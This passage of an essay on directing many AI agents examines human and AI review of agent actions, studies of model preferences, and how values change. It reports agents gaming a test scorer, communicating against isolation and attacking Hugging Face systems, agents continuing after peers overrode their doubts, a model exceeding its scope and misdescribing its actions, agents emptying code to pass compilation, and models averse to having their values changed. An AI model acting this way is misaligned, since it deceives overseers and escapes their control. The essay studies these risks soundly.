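Anthropic was about to make that AI reviewer the default in its product, so it had an interest in the result. The testers had less to lose than developers working on their own code, who might have been more careful. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have included more of the fast clickers. The experiment had no group that approved commands from a human colleague, so it can't separate trust in AI from the boredom of approving anything 50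 times. For a supervisor, though, the cause may matter less than the result, and even 17% is very low.

### What trust in an AI reviewer assumes

Since people check so badly, an obvious remedy is to have AI do the checking, with a person as backup. The published totals are enough to calculate how much the testers would have added.

| | AI reviewer blocked the command | AI reviewer allowed it |
|---|---|---|
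| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Testers refused six of the 116 commands that the AI reviewer allowed, so adding their refusals to the AI's would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the two had missed commands for unrelated reasons, testers would have refused about 16 of the 116, so the commands that were hard for the AI to recognise were apparently hard for people too.

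Two AI reviewers may share weaknesses even more closely, as the mayor's assistants did. If each misses 11% of dangerous commands, about 1.2% get past both when their mistakes are unrelated, but up to 11% do when the reviewers are copies of one model. Anyone who trusts an AI reviewer is therefore assuming that it does not share the weaknesses of the agent it checks, that it classifies the same actions as dangerous as they would, and that agents don't find ways of getting bad work past it.

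Outsiders can test some of this. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of coding work and showed Anthropic some that the reviewer missed. After Anthropic improved the reviewer, Apollo tested it on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The reviewer now caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Anthropic reports that the miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The result is encouraging, but the 7% applies only to attacks that Apollo thought of.

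Jarred Sumner supervised about 50 workflows by himself for the Bun rewrite and relied heavily on AI reviewers. In the busiest hour his agents recorded 695 changes, about one every five seconds, and he couldn't have read them all. The reviewers were copies of Claude, like the agents that wrote the code, but they saw only the change, not the author's reasoning, and were told to assume that it was wrong. One change passed memory to another component to release later, but also released it immediately. The code compiled and looked plausible, but a reviewer noticed that the program would release the same memory twice, which could crash it.

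Withholding the author's reasoning makes a reviewer less likely to accept a bad excuse, but it doesn't give the reviewer different training. A person still had to catch some of the agents' habits. When Sumner asked the agents to get the whole program to compile, they replaced functions that wouldn't compile with empty stand-ins. They also began writing long comments to justify their workarounds. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours. Changing what every reviewer looked for was a better use of his attention than repairing one function.

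The outcome seems to have been good. In the first two days of full automated testing, the number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23. Claude Code has run on the new version since 17 June, and Sumner wrote that "barely anyone noticed". The programmer Simon Willison (2026) examined his own copy of Claude Code and found convincing signs of the new version. Users noticing so little is good evidence that the program behaves as before, but weaker evidence that people can maintain it. Sumner also had two advantages that most supervisors lack. He had written the original Bun himself, and he had a million existing checks for testing the new version.

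### What happened to review at one company

Studying a whole company may show more clearly what happens when people use agents every day. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double output per engineer within a year, measured by the number of pull requests. Pull requests are proposed changes to shared code that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect.

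The company reached the goal in the tenth month. Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of human reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its level. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. Many people who still reviewed code approved it without writing anything. The share of pull requests with a reviewer's written comment fell from about 39% to about 21%.

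These percentages hide the fact that people also did more reviewing. For every 100 pull requests before the change, the figures imply roughly the following:

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| With a human review | 89 | 211 |
| With a written human comment | 39 | 65 |
| Without any human review | 11 | 99 |

Human review did not keep up with the growing number of changes. People commented on about two thirds more changes than before, but the number that no person reviewed grew ninefold.

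It is hard to tell how much harm this did. If reviewers were letting through many more obvious faults, the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change should have risen, but it did not. He and his colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that the measure misses service failures and code that has become hard to maintain. The company was also unusually favourable to AI and did not limit its spending on it, so others may not see the same increase in output.

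AI reviewers may not reduce the load on the remaining human reviewers, either. Developers surveyed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) said that AI review improved quality and speed, but those who had adopted it did not report less difficulty keeping up with the volume. One company, StrongDM, goes as far as instructing its agents that code "must not be reviewed by humans".

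Evidence from public projects is less dramatic. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers AI projects at 224 organisations on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The rate for those with traces of AI was typically about eight percentage points lower. This gap disappeared once the figures were weighted by contributor, so a few prolific people may explain much of it. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell below 30%. But this group's rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, so AI can't account for the whole difference between them and everyone else.

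### Neglect, or a better use of attention?

People who approve fewer steps may have stopped supervising, or they may have shifted their attention to the outcome. Anthropic compared new and experienced users of Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026, when the program still asked for approval of each action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of its stretches of work, compared with 5% for new users.

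Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, whereas experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction, which suggests that at least some were following the work. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The model was improving, so people may have intervened less because there was less to correct.

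People also seem to recognise some of the decisions that deserve their time. Anthropic reports that users approved 97% of requests to run a command but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. A plan takes longer to read than a command, but it covers many commands at once and lets the person object to the whole approach.

People approve dangerous commands nearly as readily as safe ones, which is evidence of neglect. An approval rate of 97% would be fine if the other 3% were the bad commands, but the testers approved over 86% of clearly dangerous commands. The rise in interruptions is also less reassuring than it looks, because people who have stopped approving each step can no longer refuse one, and interrupting is the main way left for them to object. Interruptions also reflect only the problems that people noticed. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point turned off permission requests,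 either altogether or for certain kinds of command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests turned off.

Results from real use suggest that approving each step offers little protection. In sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't asked for in 6.3% of those where people approved actions themselves and 2.4% of those where the AI reviewer did. Users chose the method, and those doing risky work may have preferred to approve each action, so riskier work could explain part of the gap. Another limitation is that a model graded the sessions. Still, together with the experiment, these figures make step-by-step approval hard to defend as a safeguard for ordinary work.

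Giving it up is therefore sensible if somebody examines the outcome before it can do harm, as Sumner did with tests and a final decision about whether to adopt the new Bun, but neglectful if nobody does. A supervisor may not know which applies to her. Her organisation could find out by planting known faults in finished work and counting how many she notices, much as the experimenters did with dangerous commands.

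### What one person can decide for a thousand agents

Some decisions take no longer for 1,000 agents than for one. Sumner spent three hours on a translation guide that served all 1,448 of Bun's files. That is seven and a half seconds per file, too little time to write useful instructions for each one separately. Setting goals is therefore the part of supervision that people can most easily keep. But a mistake in a goal spreads just as widely. When Sumner told his agents to make the code compile, they took this as permission to empty it. Testing a goal on a few agents first takes little effort compared with fixing a mistake that all of them have made.

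She can also set limits for all the agents at once, and these are more reliable when software enforces them. Some of Bun's tests used so much of the machine's capacity that Sumner needed "stronger isolation than 'please'", so he had the operating system restrict their memory and processor use. In Claude Code, users can add rules that the AI reviewer will never let an agent break. Users who keep the default rules rely on Anthropic's view of what is dangerous. Any set of limits still leaves the agents a great deal of freedom, and limits alone can't ensure that they use it as their director would want.

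A supervisor can stop every agent with one command, but she has to know when to give it. Losing two minutes was acceptable when Sumner's agents interfered with one another, because they could write the code again, but two minutes would be too long if agents were sending money to strangers. Stopping every agent also halts those that are working well, so she may hesitate to do it over a small doubt. It would help if she could pause small groups. It would also help if agents paused automatically at a spending limit until she told them to continue, so that they wouldn't keep spending just because she had missed a problem.

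Approving individual actions is the decision most likely to become a formality, even if the supervisor reviews only the most serious ones. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public programming interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If 1,000 agents each took 100 actions an hour, that would be 800 irreversible actions an hour, or one every four and a half seconds. At that rate, her approval would be almost no evidence that she agreed with an action. If each one deserved five minutes' thought, the organisation would need about 67 people to approve them, or far fewer agents.

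## Do AI agents act on their director's values or on others of their own?

However many people an organisation employs to approve irreversible actions, its agents will take most other actions without anyone looking. A director therefore has to rely on them to do what she would have wanted. The alien-preferences argument gives a reason to doubt that they will. It has three premises and a conclusion:

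1. Developers train agents by rewarding behaviour. They don't choose a set of aims and install it.
2. Different aims can produce the same behaviour in the situations that training covers, so the aims that result may match human values only in familiar situations.
3. A director can't check everything her agents do, and some of it will happen in unfamiliar situations.
4. So when she adds agents, she may be adding capability to aims that nobody chose.

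Suppose a town's housing officer directs AI agents that arrange repairs to council flats. In training, the agents earned a reward whenever a case closed. Nearly every case closed because a plumber had fixed the leak, so an agent that cared about fixing leaks would have behaved like one that cared about closing cases. Then the town introduces a rule that a case also closes if the tenant doesn't answer for a week. An agent that cares about leaks keeps trying to reach the tenant, while one that cares about closing cases sends a single message at three in the morning and waits. With 1,000 agents of the second kind, the officer's recorded backlog would shrink quickly while leaks went unrepaired.

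Developers try to choose an agent's aims, as Anthropic does with its document for Claude, but they still have to infer from the agent's behaviour whether the training worked. The first premise therefore seems true. Most of the dispute is about the second, especially whether whatever guides an agent in unfamiliar situations is consistent enough to count as a preference.

### Alien concepts and alien preferences

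An agent can share people's goals even when they can't follow its reasoning. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that a human player had about a one in 10,000 chance of choosing, and it won the game. *Beneficial Misalignment* (Cheung, 2026) takes this as a reason to judge AI by the outcomes it achieves rather than by how closely its workings resemble a human brain.

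AlphaGo's strange move served the same goal that a human player would have had. Similarly, the housing agents might use an alien concept, such as a pattern in meter readings that no plumber has a name for, to predict burst pipes, and tenants would be glad of it. If the agents messaged sleeping tenants to get their cases closed, they would be acting on an alien preference, and tenants would object because they understood what the agents were doing.

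Cheung's standard suits Go because the rules determine who has won. When agents use concepts that people don't understand, it can be harder to notice that they have preferences that differ from their director's. If the housing agents skipped a building for reasons nobody could follow, the officer might have to wait a winter to learn whether they had predicted well or had just learned to avoid tenants who complain.

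### Turning choices into a utility function

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure what language models prefer. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed pairs of these to 23 models and made each model answer "A" or "B". They also swapped the order of the options and recorded how often a model chose each outcome.

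Next they looked for a utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes so that the model tends to choose the outcome with the higher number. Models don't always give the same answer, so each outcome has an average utility μ and a spread σ:

probability of choosing outcome 1 over outcome 2 = Φ((μ₁ − μ₂) ÷ √(σ₁² + σ₂²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which here converts a difference in utility into a probability. If the averages are 1 and 0, the model should choose the first outcome about 92% of the time when both spreads are 0.5, and about 76% of the time when both are 1.

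No set of utilities can describe a model that prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea. A model that answered at random would have circular preferences like these in a quarter of all sets of three options. Mazeika and colleagues found that circular preferences became rarer as models got larger, and the largest models showed them less than 1% of the time. The fitted utilities also predicted larger models' choices more accurately. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

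Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that one life in Japan was worth about ten in the United States, and that its own wellbeing mattered more than that of a middle-class American. Larger models were more averse to having their values changed. More reassuringly, they also tended to be more opposed to gaining power by coercion.

The ratio of ten to one may exaggerate how strongly the model favoured Japan. Mazeika and colleagues calculated such ratios from curves of the form U = a × ln(N) + b, where N is the number of lives. Here a measures how much the model responds to the number, and b how much it favours the country. If a is the same for both countries, one life in the favoured country equals N lives in the other when:

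ln(N) = (difference in b) ÷ a

If the difference in b is 0.46, one life in the favoured country is worth about 1.6 in the other when a is 1, but ten when a is 0.2. A model can therefore produce a large ratio by strongly favouring one country, or by slightly favouring it and giving little weight to how many people die. Neither would be acceptable in an agent that dispatched ambulances, but the second looks more like carelessness than a view about whose lives matter.

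### Whether the preferences survive rewording

A utility function fitted to one list of statements may not predict what a model prefers when the statements change. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) tested this with 100 "ladders", series of statements that vary by degrees. For example, a model that would save a dog rather than a car should still do so if the car is slightly older. The results cast doubt on whether models have coherent values. Reasoning before answering also appeared to matter more than model size.

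Other tests in 2026 found that wording and setting had large effects:

- *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) gave 82 models a choice between individual and group interests in two logically equivalent wordings. Models chose the same option 4.3% of the time with one wording and 68.8% with the other.
- *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that a model's ranking of countries shifted with the context of its deployment.
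- *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) found that the choice of prompt could activate or suppress models' preferences.

The original procedure does replicate. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated it with seven newer models, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices held back for testing. But the paper also reports a gap between these utilities and the models' behaviour. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) similarly found that preferences inferred from models' choices of action under uncertainty described their later actions much better than the models' stated preferences did.

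*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) therefore made 20 models from ten companies carry out the tasks they chose. All 20 had similar preferences among questions and among occupational tasks. They also chose the short version of a task more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative. These preferences are less alarming than a value placed on American lives, but they may matter more to someone directing a swarm. In an office of 50 people, workers dislike different jobs, so their inclinations partly cancel out. A thousand copies of one model would have the same inclinations, and switching to another company's model might not help.

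On present evidence, the critics seem right that models' stated preferences don't form a stable system of values. That doesn't help the housing officer much, because she wouldn't have chosen her agents' aims whether they differed consistently from hers or changed with the wording of a tenant's complaint.

### How intent gets lost between layers

Some of what the officer wants may be lost before any agent starts work. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) found that people conveyed their preferences to an AI system better through choices they had made than through written instructions. Many didn't recognise which method worked better for them. The officer might write "urgent repairs first" and forget to say that a broken lift is urgent if a tenant can't use the stairs.

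More of the director's requirements can be lost when agents delegate to other agents. If each layer independently passes on 95% of the requirements it receives, about 77% (0.95⁵) remain after five layers.

| Layers | Share of requirements that survives |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 86% |
| 5 | 77% |
| 10 | 60% |

The 95% is only an illustration, and the losses may well be related. If every layer runs on the same model, each may tend to drop the same requirement, such as courtesy to tenants. In the extreme case, the first layer drops everything that the others would have dropped, and 95% survives all five layers. The officer's instructions then lose less overall, but they lose courtesy every time, and no layer is likely to detect the omission. If the losses were independent, she could compare the instructions that reached two groups of agents and see where they differed.

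One mistake can also cause others, because an agent that receives a garbled goal has a harder time working out what the remaining requirements are for. If the share of requirements passed on fell by five percentage points at each layer, from 95% at the first to 75% at the fifth, only 44% would remain after the fifth.

Correction between layers can restore much of the intent. Suppose each layer would drop 5% of the intent, but checks its orders against the officer's original text and restores four fifths of that loss. Each layer then passes on 99%, and about 95% survives five layers. The check has to be against the original, because an agent that only compares its orders with those of the agent above will copy that agent's mistakes, as each new model can in iterated amplification. An agent also cannot restore what the officer never wrote down unless it asks her.

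These calculations only cover requirements that disappear. Agents can also acquire new goals from one another.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the agents' messages and written reasoning. They reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another were communicating without permission. Over several days, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents took part in the attack.

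Many of these agents had tasks they could not complete in the intended way. Wijk and colleagues judged that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it, rather than to steal answers. The agents already had answers the scorer would have accepted, but they wrongly believed it would check how they had obtained them.

One agent coordinated much of this work, with no person above it. It sent out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues sampled, nine had received work that could be traced back to the coordinating agent.

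According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents didn't consistently distrust goals from other agents. One agent wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems and paused, but continued after another agent told it to go ahead. Some agents refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a real person, and the agent that had proposed the plan dropped it.

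OpenAI's findings support the first premise of the alien-preferences argument. Elaborate cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and the training reinforced it. OpenAI also believes the unauthorised communication began because agents had learned to collaborate in training and then did so where they shouldn't have. The company had rewarded high scores and teamwork, and the agents worked hard at both in an unfamiliar situation.

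Wijk and colleagues had only six days on site, and they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to analyse the transcripts. They warn that it may have made the agents' reasoning look better than it was.

### Errors of scope or rival values

The agents' behaviour doesn't necessarily mean that they had values of their own. OpenAI said that the agents were only trying to solve the evaluation, and Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). On this view, the agents went too far in pursuing an assigned goal.

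OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra for overstepping its authorised scope partly supports this reading. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become less likely to give up on difficult tasks, but sometimes continued without asking permission or used outside tools when doing so could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to keep an agent within its limits while letting it push through obstacles. This behaviour sounds more like excessive persistence than a rival goal. But Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model also sometimes described its actions inaccurately, which is harder to explain as persistence.

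Agents also seem to follow instructions in most of their work. Sumner could hardly have replaced Bun in 11 days if his agents had been pursuing other goals. Anthropic rated the misalignment risk of Claude Opus 5.5 as "low". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra, which the company did release, stayed within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour.

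Both companies assessed their own products, though. OpenAI also acknowledges that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, so flags may have fallen partly because there was less for a monitor to detect.

Even in the July test, only about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched joined the unauthorised discussion. But of the 533 active there as the attack grew, over 90% quickly joined the attack. Many of the other agents may have behaved well only because they never came across the discussion.

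The UK government's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra in simulated hacking exercises without OpenAI's standard safeguards. Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. In some runs, Astra attacked targets even though its instructions said that anything not listed was out of scope. Sometimes it reasoned that an action was out of scope and then went ahead, for example because the action seemed harmless. The higher attack rate is consistent with OpenAI's result, because a model can behave better on ordinary coding tasks and worse in hacking exercises.

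Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote that the attack was out of scope, so they hadn't misunderstood their scope. If they made an error of scope, it was to give the limits too little weight against finishing the task.

OpenAI found that the model's tendency to break into other systems during the July test could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. If the model had a firm aim of its own, a change of setting probably wouldn't have made such a difference. But the second premise of the alien-preferences argument also predicts good behaviour in familiar settings and bad behaviour in unfamiliar ones.

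Experimenters could distinguish the two readings better by changing the assigned task and observing what the agent still pursues.

| What the experimenter does | If the agent gives limits too little weight | If the agent has a rival aim |
|---|---|---|
| Lets it report an impossible task without penalty | It reports the task and stops | It looks for another way to get what it wants |
| Cancels the task halfway through | It stops | It carries on if it can |
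| Gives it many unrelated tasks | It oversteps in different ways, depending on the task | It seeks the same thing each time |
| Makes overstepping harm the assigned task | It stays within its limits | It accepts a worse result on the task |

OpenAI has begun rewarding models for identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely. This may prevent similar incidents, but it makes the first test less informative, because a model with a rival aim could learn to report impossible tasks too.

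The Hugging Face transcripts contain some evidence on the last test. Some agents ended their own runs early to get information for the others, which suggests an aim beyond the assigned task. But several believed they had already ruined their chances of passing, so they had little to lose. Another agent abandoned an experiment minutes before submitting its work because the experiment might have made it fail. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether the agents would have done anything more harmful in other circumstances. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to cover this and to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour.

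The housing officer could try a version of the last test by telling her agents that she will judge them only by completed repairs, and that closing a case without one will count against them. If they understood this and still closed cases at the expense of repairs, she would have good evidence that closing cases had been their goal all along.

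## When is a change in values a loss?

The housing officer can judge her agents against what she wants, but what she wants may change after some years of working with them. She might once have cared most about tenants in the worst flats and now care most about keeping the backlog short. The agents may not be the cause, since people's values also change without any AI. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) collects evidence of this from psychology and economics. Priorities shift as people age, generations differ partly because of how secure life was when they were young, and people often like an option more once they have chosen it.

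Some changes in values are improvements. John Newton captained slave ships in the early 1750s and, by his own account, had no scruples about the trade at the time. In 1788 he published a pamphlet against it, calling it "a business at which my heart now shudders". Hardly anyone today would call this a loss. Calling a change in values erosion requires a test that excludes Newton's change of heart but includes, say, a cult's effect on a new member.

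### Keeping present values fixed

The simplest test counts every change as a loss, and its best support comes from an argument about AI. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any system with a goal will try to protect that goal. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, included goal protection among the aims that agents would have reason to pursue whatever else they wanted. An agent compares plans by its present goal, and it would do less to achieve that goal if it stopped wanting it, so changing the goal looks like a bad plan.

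People sometimes reason this way too. A mother would refuse a pill that made her stop loving her son, even if she knew she would be just as happy afterwards and never miss him.

But the argument predicts what agents will tend to do, and it applies to bad goals as well as good ones. The young Newton had the same reason to protect his indifference to slavery. One reply is that only a person's deepest values should stay fixed, and that Newton had always cared about suffering but hadn't understood what the slave trade involved. This is hard to believe of a man who had commanded slave ships. The reply also makes the test useless, because after any change, someone can suppose that a deeper value stayed the same.

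### Asking the earlier self

A more flexible test accepts a change if the person would have approved of it beforehand. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe a case that this test handles well. Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might soothe her worries instead, if that were easier than keeping her on a diet. She would end up eating fast food without guilt, which would have horrified her when she asked for help.

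However, the young Newton would have rejected his older self's opinions. The test could allow for gradual change by asking only whether each self approves of the next small step, but that creates a different problem.

Scott Alexander gives an example in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012). Someone offers Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that makes him 1% less reluctant to kill. He accepts, because he would still be very unlikely to hurt anyone and could give the money to charity. Then he receives the same offer again. Suppose that every version of Gandhi is comfortable with losing up to five more percentage points of the original reluctance. The original Gandhi plans to stop at 95%, but the Gandhi at 95% is comfortable with going down to 90%, and the Gandhi at 90% is comfortable with 85%. After 100 pills he has $100 million and no reluctance left, and he approved of every pill when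 he took it.

The original Gandhi would have refused a single pill with the same effect. If we require approval only from the self just before each step, we permit almost any change that happens slowly enough, but requiring the original self's approval means rejecting Newton's change in values.

Gandhi could protect himself by committing in advance to a limit. Alexander suggests that he swear to take only five pills, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. Five is arbitrary, but once Gandhi has chosen it, a sixth pill means abandoning the only limit he has. The threat must still deter him after he has taken the five pills. At 95%, he could earn another $5 million before reaching a point that troubled him, so he would have to value the possessions at more than that. The pills also shouldn't change how much he values what he stands to lose.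 A threat to tell the world that he had betrayed non-violence, for example, would frighten him less with every pill.

Commitments are harder to make when people can't measure how much something is influencing them. The novelist who drafts with AI can't measure how much each tidy plot has changed her taste, though she could write one chapter a year without the assistant and ask a longtime reader to compare it with her earlier work. A commitment can also protect a bad value, since the young Newton could have sworn to stay in the slave trade. Commitments are most useful to people who already know which change they want to avoid, as Alice did. Even then, if Alice later asks for fast food and means it, her assistant has to decide whether to follow her earlier commitment or her current request.

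### Asking the later self

Newton's change is easy to accept if the older Newton judges it. The later view also seems the right one to consult about changes that people can't properly assess beforehand. *Choosing for Changing Selves I* gives the example of someone who is deciding whether to become a parent and expects that having a child will change her values. Her present values might count against having a child, while her future values might count in favour.

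One of Kanwal and Tran's conditions for an acceptable AI system is that the person, looking back, does not wish things had gone another way that was readily available.

But a successful manipulator also produces approval. A woman whose cult has persuaded her to abandon her family may be sincerely grateful to it, and Gandhi after 100 pills has no regrets. The more completely someone changes a person's values, the more likely that person is to approve of the change. Kanwal and Tran recognise this danger and want limits on manipulation, but setting those limits requires a separate account of what manipulation is.

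### Asking what the person would endorse on reflection

A better judge might be the person as she would be if she knew the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and had plenty of time. Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that AI should pursue what humanity would want under roughly these conditions. He called this "coherent extrapolated volition". This standard fits the earlier cases well. Newton would probably still have felt revulsion however long he thought about it, while the cult member might leave if she learned how its leaders had recruited her.

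But nobody can consult this ideal judge, and there may be more than one. Someone who reads a powerful defence of animal rights before ever keeping animals may reach a different view from someone who reads it after ten years of farming, even if both eventually learn the same facts. Carlsmith had a similar worry about enhanced people. An AI system that guides the reflection could affect the result just by choosing what to present first.

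A change can also be wrong even if people would have endorsed it on reflection. Suppose a government secretly added to the water a drug that made everyone care more about strangers. Most citizens might have reached the same values after enough thought, but they could still reasonably object to the drug.

### Judging how the change came about

The citizens object to the process. Nora Ammann makes process the main test in *The Value Change Problem* (2023), a series of essays on AI and changing values. She compares two people who come to love jazz. One suspects that he is missing something, so he listens closely for weeks and goes to concerts until he begins to enjoy them. The other joins a cult that worships jazz and uses psychological pressure and drugs to make its members love it. They end up with the same taste, but only the first directed the change and could have stopped.

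In *Risks from causing illegitimate value change*, Ammann calls a change illegitimate when something significantly impedes a person's ability to determine it and correct its course. Recommender systems, which choose what to show people online, are the main present-day example. Someone who becomes obsessed with jazz because a video site kept suggesting it is somewhere between the two jazz lovers. Nobody forced this person to watch, but the company chose its methods to make money, and those methods may encourage compulsive viewing. Ammann also considers preventing legitimate change a harm. An AI assistant that based its hobby suggestions only on a man's recorded tastes might keep him from discovering a new one.

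This test deals with Newton, the cult member and the drugged citizens without anyone having to decide which values are correct. But a man could become racist through reading he chose freely, checking his reasons as he went and able to stop whenever he liked. On Ammann's account nobody would have wronged him, though his neighbours would have good reason to want him to change back. The test has the opposite problem with children, who have little control over how their parents teach them not to hit people, though few of us would call the result illegitimate. Ammann accepts that the account still needs work on parenting and education.

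Gandhi is a harder case because he could refuse any pill, but he loses the wish to refuse. A useful version of the process test must therefore require that the process preserve a person's motive to stop as well as her ability to stop. Otherwise, any addictive product would pass as long as users could turn it off.

### When the AI's actions change what people want

Developers have to choose between some of these tests, whether they mean to or not. They commonly train AI systems to maximise a reward function, which assigns each result a number for how much the person wants it. Carroll and colleagues point out that this normally assumes that the person's wants stay fixed. If the system can change those wants, somebody has to decide which version of them it should serve.

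Suppose an assistant works with the novelist for two years and can treat her strange plots in three ways. She rates each year's writing from 0 to 10. If the assistant pushes her towards tidy plots, she comes to prefer them by the second year.

| What the assistant does | Both years rated by her original self | Each year rated by her self at the time | Both years rated by her final self |
|---|---|---|---|
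| Helps with her strange plots | 5 + 5 = 10 | 5 + 5 = 10 | 5 + 5 = 10 |
| Tidies them a little, then completely | 4 + 1 = 5 | 4 + 9 = 13 | 3 + 9 = 12 |
| Insists on tidy plots from the start | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 9 = 9 | 9 + 9 = 18 |

An assistant that served her original self would help with the strange plots. One that tried to maximize her total satisfaction, as she felt it at each moment, would change her gradually. One that served her final self would change her as fast as possible.

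Carroll and colleagues find similar choices in existing methods. Recommender systems that learn from clicks roughly serve users as they are at each moment. Chatbots that learn from people's ratings of finished answers come closer to serving users as they are at the end, so training rewards winning the rater over, even by flattery or by hiding information.

Serving the original self isn't safe either. A therapy chatbot that learned a man's wishes while he approved of his unhealthy habits of thought might keep encouraging those habits and make it harder for him to change. An AI system might even change a person to satisfy wants that she then loses. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although being one wouldn't make him happy. An AI system that served this ambition would push him into a life he came to hate.

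Ratings alone aren't enough to tell which influence is good. Carroll and colleagues imagine Bob, who would rate being shown conspiracy theories at −100. Once he has seen some, he becomes a believer and rates each further showing at +100. If leaving him alone counts as zero, and a system adds up the ratings he gives at each showing, converting him yields a higher total by the third showing. If Bob were instead taken to exercise classes that he dreads at first and then enjoys, the totals could be identical, but the influence seems much more acceptable.

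Limiting how far ahead a system plans is only a partial remedy. A system that planned one step ahead would have no incentive to convert Bob, but it might choose misleading headlines that got an immediate click and later lost his trust. A system that planned further ahead could take that loss of trust into account, but also the benefit of converting him.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to choose whose wants count and find faults in all of them. Their most cautious proposal lets an AI system act only if every self that the person could become would rate the result at least as highly as if the system had done nothing. Suppose the novelist would rate her unaided work at 4 a year, or 8 in total. Both tidying plans would fail because her original self rates them at only 5 and 1. Helping with her strange plots would pass by her present standards, but if she could come to love tidy plots,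 that later self might think the help made the books worse. The assistant would then have to withhold help that the novelist wants because a self she might never become would object. Kanwal and Tran make the related criticism that the rule would probably often recommend doing nothing, since doing nothing always passes.

### Whether descendants have to share our values

Some writers would object to searching for ways to prevent loss, because later generations have always had different values from earlier ones. For example, the economist Robin Hanson argued in *Most AI Fear Is Future Fear* (2023) that much of the worry about AI with strange values would apply equally to human descendants, who would probably also come to differ greatly from us. He also considers AI systems our descendants, since people make them and they inherit much of human culture.

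Hanson doesn't welcome every change, though. In *Beware Cultural Drift* (2024), he argued that cultures used to improve because there were many of them and those with harmful customs tended to die out. Today there are fewer distinct cultures, they change faster, and war, famine and disease eliminate fewer of them. Values can therefore drift in directions that make a society less able to survive, and he considers falling birth rates a sign of this.

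The two positions are consistent if we judge a change in values by whether those who adopt it can last. The Shakers, a celibate Christian sect, had several thousand members in the 19th century and have only a handful now, so a concern for survival isn't trivial. But their decline doesn't show that they were wrong about how to live, and survival doesn't show that a group's values are good, since slave-holding empires lasted for centuries.

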